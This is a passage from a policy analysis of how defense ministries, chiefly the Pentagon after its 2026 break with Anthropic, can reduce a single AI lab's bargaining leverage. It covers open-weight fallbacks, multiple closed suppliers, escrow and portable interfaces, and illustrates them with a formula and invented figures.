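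France failed to get European money for its Arcadia program in October 2026 because the project was judged too French for the time being, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). Partners who share the cost expect a share of the work and a say over the result, so France would give up some of the control that a national program is meant to keep. Secrecy also makes the Asgard machine hard to share, because it can process data marked "Spécial France", which France does not show to foreigners.

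Countries can share standards and tests more easily than factories or secrets. France has proposed a NATO center of excellence for defense AI, possibly in Rennes and opening in summer 2027, to exchange methods, experience and technical standards. The plan faces resistance because some allies, led by the United States, want NATO to have fewer such centers. Le Gleut and colleagues recommend going ahead with the French proposal. If that fails, a few European ministries could start on their own with a common test set for open-weight models.

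### Buying the best American model

An ally might reasonably question whether open-weight models are worth the effort. American closed models are better, particularly for cyber operations, and the supplier maintains them, so the defense ministry doesn't have to hire scarce specialists. Using the same systems as US forces could also make joint operations easier. Many allies already fly the F-35 and could not keep it in service for long without American help, so relying on one more American system may seem to add little risk.

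A government that already depends on Washington for its F-35s has more reason to ensure that a dispute with Washington would not also disrupt its intelligence analysis and planning. It also cannot assume that the best models will stay on sale, since the June 2026 licence requirement applied to the kind of closed models it would most want. A small ally would also have far less chance than the Pentagon of changing a lab's terms, and Anthropic held to two limits even when its own government threatened to compel it.

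These replies support keeping an alternative more than they support refusing to buy. According to LeMagIT, French forces allow software from outside Europe but generally confine it to non-sensitive work and to the ministry's protected data centers. Another ally could rent an American closed model for cyber defense and run an open-weight model on its own machines for essential work. It would need to use the open-weight model regularly and keep the servers updated, or the model would give little protection if an export licence lapsed.

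## Judging whether a single lab's leverage falls

A ministry with an alternative in reserve can bargain harder with its main supplier, even if it never uses the alternative. A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how much harder.

### The most a lab can extract

If talks with a lab fail, the ministry loses the lab's model, falls back on its next best option and pays to switch. It should therefore accept any demand that costs it less than leaving would:

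most the lab can extract = value of its model − value of the best fallback + cost of switching

The fallback's value is its benefit to the ministry minus the cost of its servers, staff and licence. The lab's demand may be a price, or a contract term such as a ban on a particular use, if the ministry can put a cost on that term.

The figures in this example are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. Suppose a closed model is worth 500 to a ministry with no fallback, and switching would cost 100 in rewritten software and retrained staff. The lab can extract up to 500 − 0 + 100 = 600. If the ministry installs an open-weight model worth 350 and arranges its software so that switching costs 40, the limit falls to 500 − 350 + 40 = 190. For offensive cyber operations, the open model might be worth only 50, so the limit would fall only to 500 − 50 + 40 = 490. Cheaper switching accounts for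 60 of that 110 reduction.

A lab will seldom get the full limit. If serving the ministry costs the lab 50 and the two sides split the gain from a deal equally, the price is halfway between 50 and the limit. The price is then 325 without a fallback and 120 with the open model.

A lab's leverage depends only on the ministry's best fallback. If a rival closed model is worth 430 after its price and costs 60 to switch to, the first lab can extract at most 130, and an open model worth 350 doesn't lower that limit. The open model matters if all the closed labs insist on the same term, or if an export rule stops them all at once. The limit is then 190 with the open model and 600 without it. If the chance of this is one in ten each year, having the open model lowers the limit by an average of 41 a year, which is a rough estimate of its value as insurance.

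A lab's leverage can rise even when open models improve. If the closed model improves from 500 to 700 while the open one improves from 350 to 500, the limit rises from 190 to 240. The ministry has better AI than before, but would lose more by leaving the lab.

The formula leaves out a government's power to compel a supplier. The Pentagon, unlike its allies, can compel American labs, so these numbers make its position look worse than it is.

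### Why an untested fallback counts for little

The figure of 350 assumes that the open model works when the ministry needs it. Suppose the ministry has downloaded the weights but never run them on real work, and its engineers see a 40 percent chance that the model would do the job in time. The model's expected value is then 0.4 × 350 = 140. Switching still costs 100 because the model isn't connected to the ministry's systems, so the lab can charge up to 500 − 140 + 100 = 460. Testing and connecting the model would lower that limit by 270. If the ministry and the lab split the gain equally, the price would fall by 135.

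Delay has a similar effect. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that going from a public call for proposals to permission to operate on the department's networks "could be 18 months". His office is trying to shorten the process. A model that enters it only when a dispute begins cannot serve as a fallback for the first year, however good it is. A lab whose engineers work alongside the ministry's staff will probably know which alternatives are already running.

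Reflection was an untested fallback of this kind when the Pentagon signed an agreement with it in May 2026, although eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* suggested the department might get private early builds. Unless those builds were already good enough for classified work, the agreement gave the Pentagon little leverage at the time.

A tested fallback also loses value as closed models improve and the ministry's needs change. If its value falls from 350 to 250 over a year without an update, the limit rises from 190 to 290.

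### What replaced Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the closest thing to a real test of these ideas. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that in February 2026 Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, and that a senior official conceded replacing it would be massively disruptive. The value of the fallback in the formula was therefore close to zero. Emil Michael has said he recognized this dependence after the January raid in Venezuela, when Anthropic asked its partner Palantir about Claude's part in the operation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that the department was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

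By mid-March Michael sounded much more relaxed, saying that the leading closed models were proving largely interchangeable and that the disruption would be "minimal", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's model was already running. But in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Stanley said it would take more than a month even to start moving US operations in Iran off Anthropic's products.

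Accounts of what happened next conflict. On September 10 Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, and that Palantir's Maven Smart System, the military's main platform for combining intelligence and other data, had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources said Claude was part of Maven and still widely used for intelligence analysis and operations against Iran after the end-of-August deadline, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*. Michael had a reason to make Claude look easy to replace, and the BBC relied largely on unnamed former officials and contractors.

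A spokesperson confirmed that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products only after the D.C. Circuit's September 25 ruling, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The change therefore took about seven months or more from Trump's February 27 order, during a war and under strong political pressure to hurry.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a new model in place of Claude is simple, but the Pentagon also had to rebuild the connections to other software, get security approval and retrain people. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* also quotes Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, who worried that users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. PYMNTS relays a Reuters report that some users were reluctant to give up Anthropic's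 tools, which many reportedly thought were better than the alternatives.

Claude's work went to models from rival closed labs. In June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September Michael was saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. None of these reports shows Nvidia's Nemotron or Reflection taking over any of the work. Some use of Nemotron could be secret, but Reflection released its first model in October, when the move away from Claude was nearly complete by Michael's account.

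### The May 2026 agreements

The order in which companies signed also suggests that open weights had little influence on the closed labs. Axios's source said in February that xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level. OpenAI announced its deal on February 27, and Google reportedly signed one for classified work shortly before the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies on May 1. A Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima describes the Nvidia and Reflection deals in that group as new, while OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, already had deals. The open-weight suppliers signed too late to explain why the closed labs first agreed, but they may still help the Pentagon when those labs' contracts come up for renewal.

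Michael said on the podcast that he wanted all the labs on the same terms because he needed redundancy. The department's statement described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use", according to DW. But many of the companies said their deals included commitments against mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to To Vima. The Pentagon says such activities are illegal and that it wouldn't carry them out. If so, the commitments barely restrict it, and its agreeing to them isn't evidence that the labs had much leverage. Still, the commitments show that bargaining over limits continued after the Pentagon replaced one lab.

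Axios also reports that an official called the fight with Anthropic a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three labs. Labs that saw what happened to Anthropic might give way on terms even if the Pentagon had no good substitute for them. So if labs become more compliant, better substitutes may not be the reason.

Outsiders can't tell whether any lab now gets less for the same service, because the published contract values don't include prices from before and after the May agreements. The Pentagon's July 2025 awards to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic were worth up to $800 million in total, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Each lab had the same $200 million ceiling, although Claude was later the only model on the classified networks, and the amounts actually spent may differ from the ceilings. For the May agreements, Breaking Defense learned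 only that some companies were already on contract and others were still finalizing details.

The clearest sign that one lab kept some leverage comes from cyber operations. Breaking Defense reports that the National Security Agency was said to be using Anthropic's Mythos despite the ban. The government also drafted policies that would let agencies use it, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* relays a BBC source's claim that Pentagon staff had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute. Michael himself called Mythos a "separate national security moment". These reports fit the case where the fallback is worth only 50. A department that can do without a lab for summaries and planning may still make exceptions for that lab's best cyber model.

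### GenAI.mil and its closed assistants

Most of the department's staff are more likely to use AI on GenAI.mil than on a classified network. The platform opened in December 2025 with a closed assistant, Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added two more closed assistants, ChatGPT Mil and Grok, both approved for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

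Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly. BGR reported 1.1 million users early in 2026, and MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reported 1.7 million by the end of August. The latest figure is more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The earlier figures count everyone who has ever used the platform, so they don't measure how much work people do on it.

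When the department announced it was adding Grok, it claimed the addition was "eliminating vendor lock". For simple chat, this is partly fair. A clerk who dislikes one assistant's draft can paste the same request into another, and if the department dropped one company, its staff would still have other assistants to use.

For more complicated work, the claim is doubtful. ChatGPT Mil offers projects and custom versions of the assistant, and Grok has reusable "playbooks" meant to capture what an institution knows. These features make switching harder unless staff can export their work in a form that another product accepts. For example, a logistics office that spends a year building playbooks in Grok may have to rebuild them when it leaves. BGR quotes a defense official who called the platform "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into".

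Another official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no API, the programming interface through which other software can call a model. The official could not build agents or use the models inside an inbox. The lack of an API makes leaving easier for now, because few other systems can depend on the platform. Adding one would make the assistants more useful, and the department would then have to decide whether its programmers write to a common standard or to each company's own.

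Offering an open-weight assistant on the same menu would let the department test its fallback on ordinary work. Managers could see how often staff went back to a closed model to finish the job, and the department could replace a guess like the invented 350 with a figure based on its own tasks.

### What "government-owned" can mean

Reports that the Pentagon was working on government-owned models rest on a remark Stanley made in March 2026. eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* quotes him saying that the department was bringing several language models "into the appropriate government-owned environments". "Government-owned" here describes the computer systems, while the models eWeek names belong to their developers, OpenAI and xAI.

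As with Claude Gov, hosting a closed model this way protects against a sudden cut-off, but the developer still controls the next version, so the hosted model isn't an independent fallback.

NVIDIA and Palantir offer something closer to government ownership. According to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, Palantir adapts Nemotron models for government agencies, which run them on their own infrastructure and keep "full ownership of the resulting models", including the weights. An agency could continue using its model if either company withdrew. But this account comes from a vendor and includes no named defense customer or test results, so the model's value as a fallback is unknown.

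The Pentagon could also train its own model, at much greater expense and with no assurance of a better result. Stanley has said that the department will adopt commercial models, customize them with its own data and build its own "bespoke capabilities as necessary", in Defense One's paraphrase. He also said he would rather license software than own it, because the supplier then handles development. Licensing is reasonable for a product with several close substitutes, but if other systems come to depend on the product, it repeats the deal that the Air Force regretted with the F-35.

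### Where the leverage may go

Palantir's position strengthened as Anthropic's weakened. By September 2026 every US combatant command used Maven, and Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. He wants to extend it to supply chains, force readiness and budgets. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that in March Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved to make Maven a program of record, which he said would give it stable funding. Some allies also share intelligence with Washington through Maven, TVN24 reports, so the Pentagon could not replace it without involving them.

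The same formula works for an integrator. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a platform is worth 2,000 a year, the best alternative is worth 600, and moving all the data and users would cost 500. The integrator can extract up to 2,000 − 600 + 500 = 1,900. If it also buys the models that run inside the platform and charges the ministry a fixed fee, it keeps any savings from lower model prices until the ministry renegotiates, so the integrator may be the one that benefits when the ministry makes the labs compete.

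Owning the weights gives the ministry only partial protection. In the arrangement NVIDIA describes, the agency owns its customized model, but Palantir's software controls who may see which data and how the model accesses it. An agency that left Palantir could keep the weights but would have to rebuild those access controls and data connections. So a ministry that wants to depend less on an integrator should also keep its data, access permissions, and connections to its other systems in forms that a competing integrator can use.

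Cloud companies have less leverage, at least in the United States, where Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all host defense work. According to Defense One, Rand Waldron of Oracle told Nextgov/FCW that officials have asked cloud providers to make their services connect with one another to avoid lock-in. He sells such services, but the request would make sense for the Pentagon. The risk is greater where one company supplies both the model and other infrastructure. Google sells both computing and Gemini. SpaceX sells Grok, and Layton, in a commentary for Federal News Network, expects the Pentagon to rely on SpaceX for battlefield communications too. A ministry could find it hard to drop a company's model if it also needs that company's satellites.

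Nvidia is the most important case for open weights. It makes chips and the Nemotron models, backs Reflection, and agreed in 2026 to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A ministry that turned to open models to avoid depending on closed labs could end up relying on Nvidia for hardware, software, models and downloads.

Some of this dependence is easy to reduce. A ministry can store its own copies of weights instead of relying on Hugging Face, and it can include at least one model from a developer that Nvidia doesn't back. Dependence on Nvidia's chips is harder to reduce, because engineers have to adapt the software and repeat the tests before models can run on other makers' hardware. The closed labs' services often run on Nvidia chips as well, so a shortage or price rise would affect the ministry whichever kind of model it used. With open weights, however, the ministry decides which chips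 to buy instead of the lab.

### Other remedies

Open weights are one of several ways to reduce a lab's leverage. The table applies the formula to six arrangements, again using invented figures in millions of dollars a year and assuming the closed model is worth 500.

| Arrangement | Value of best fallback | Cost of switching | Most the lab can extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in reserve | 0 | 100 | 600 |
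| Portable interface only | 0 | 40 | 540 |
| Open weights, untested | 140 | 100 | 460 |
| Closed weights in escrow | 225 | 40 | 315 |
| Open weights, tested, with a portable interface | 350 | 40 | 190 |
| Rival closed model, already running | 430 | 60 | 130 |

The Pentagon's main remedy is to keep several closed suppliers. Waldron said of its officials, "They want to replace Anthropic with four model providers." This approach gives the Pentagon strong models for a wide range of work, and the 2026 switch shows that it can be done. It costs more to run because each model needs its own approval and testing, and Layton concedes that combining many vendors makes integration harder.

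The main weakness of renting from several closed labs is that they can all fail a ministry at the same time. Axios reports that executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Amodei's concerns about military use and might also fear revolts among their engineers. In 2018 Google abandoned its work on an earlier project, also called Maven, after its staff protested. If a ministry abroad rents four American models, the US government can also restrict all four.

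In an escrow arrangement, a neutral third party would hold the closed model's weights and release them to the ministry if certain events occurred, such as the developer's bankruptcy. Companies have long used escrow for software source code. The table's escrow row assumes that the copy is worth 450 but that the contract releases it in only half the situations where the ministry would need it.

The release conditions are the hard part to negotiate. Bankruptcy is easier to define than a dispute over permitted uses, and the lab would resist a clause that handed over its most valuable asset whenever the customer disliked its terms. In the Anthropic case the government itself ended the relationship, which an ordinary escrow clause might not cover. The third party would also have to receive each new version, with the software needed to run it, and protect the files from theft. Ministry staff should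 regularly test a restored copy to confirm that the fallback works.

If CSIS is right that closed developers are unlikely to share their weights with other vendors, those developers would probably also resist a broad escrow agreement. But a ministry with a good open model might still get escrow terms that a closed developer would otherwise refuse.

A portable interface gives the ministry's software one way to send requests to any model and receive the answers. It reduces the cost of rewriting programs but doesn't supply a better fallback, so by itself it lowers the limit only from 600 to 540. It is more useful with a second model behind it, because the ministry can send the same request to both and compare the results. Even with the interface, instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, and users still have to learn the new model's mistakes.

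For office work, a ministry could reasonably use two closed suppliers through a common interface and keep a tested open model in case both became unavailable. In offensive cyber operations, where an open model is a much less useful fallback, a second closed supplier would probably reduce the first one's leverage more than an open model would. Units without a reliable connection need a local model in any case.

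### Signs that leverage has fallen

The number of signed agreements is a poor sign, because a company can sign long before its model does any work. The number of users is no better. Two million people on GenAI.mil may mean that the department has more choice or that it would find leaving harder. Official promises never again to depend on one vendor show what the department wants. Better evidence would include:

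- Prices fall, or terms improve, for the same service at renewal. The comparison should allow for the general fall in AI prices, since every customer benefits from that. Auditors could make it even if the contracts stay secret.
- The ministry changes models in weeks. Removing Claude took the Pentagon about seven months or more, which gives later exercises a baseline. A useful exercise would switch a working unit to the fallback for several days without warning and record what stopped working.
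- An open-weight model does regular work on GenAI.mil or Maven, and the department can say what share of tasks it completes without help from a closed one.
- Officials stop needing exceptions for one lab's product. Continued use of Mythos during a ban on Anthropic would point the other way.
- A lab refuses a term and the ministry moves that work elsewhere without threatening the company. Threats can make a supplier give way, but they leave the ministry's fallback no better than it was.
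- A second company wins the work of retuning a model or maintaining a platform that another company built. If the original integrator keeps winning without competition, it may have gained the leverage that the labs lost.
- The combined bill for models, integration, hosting and chips falls for a given amount of work. If the price of models drops while the integrator's fee or the hardware cost rises by as much, the ministry has only changed whom it pays.
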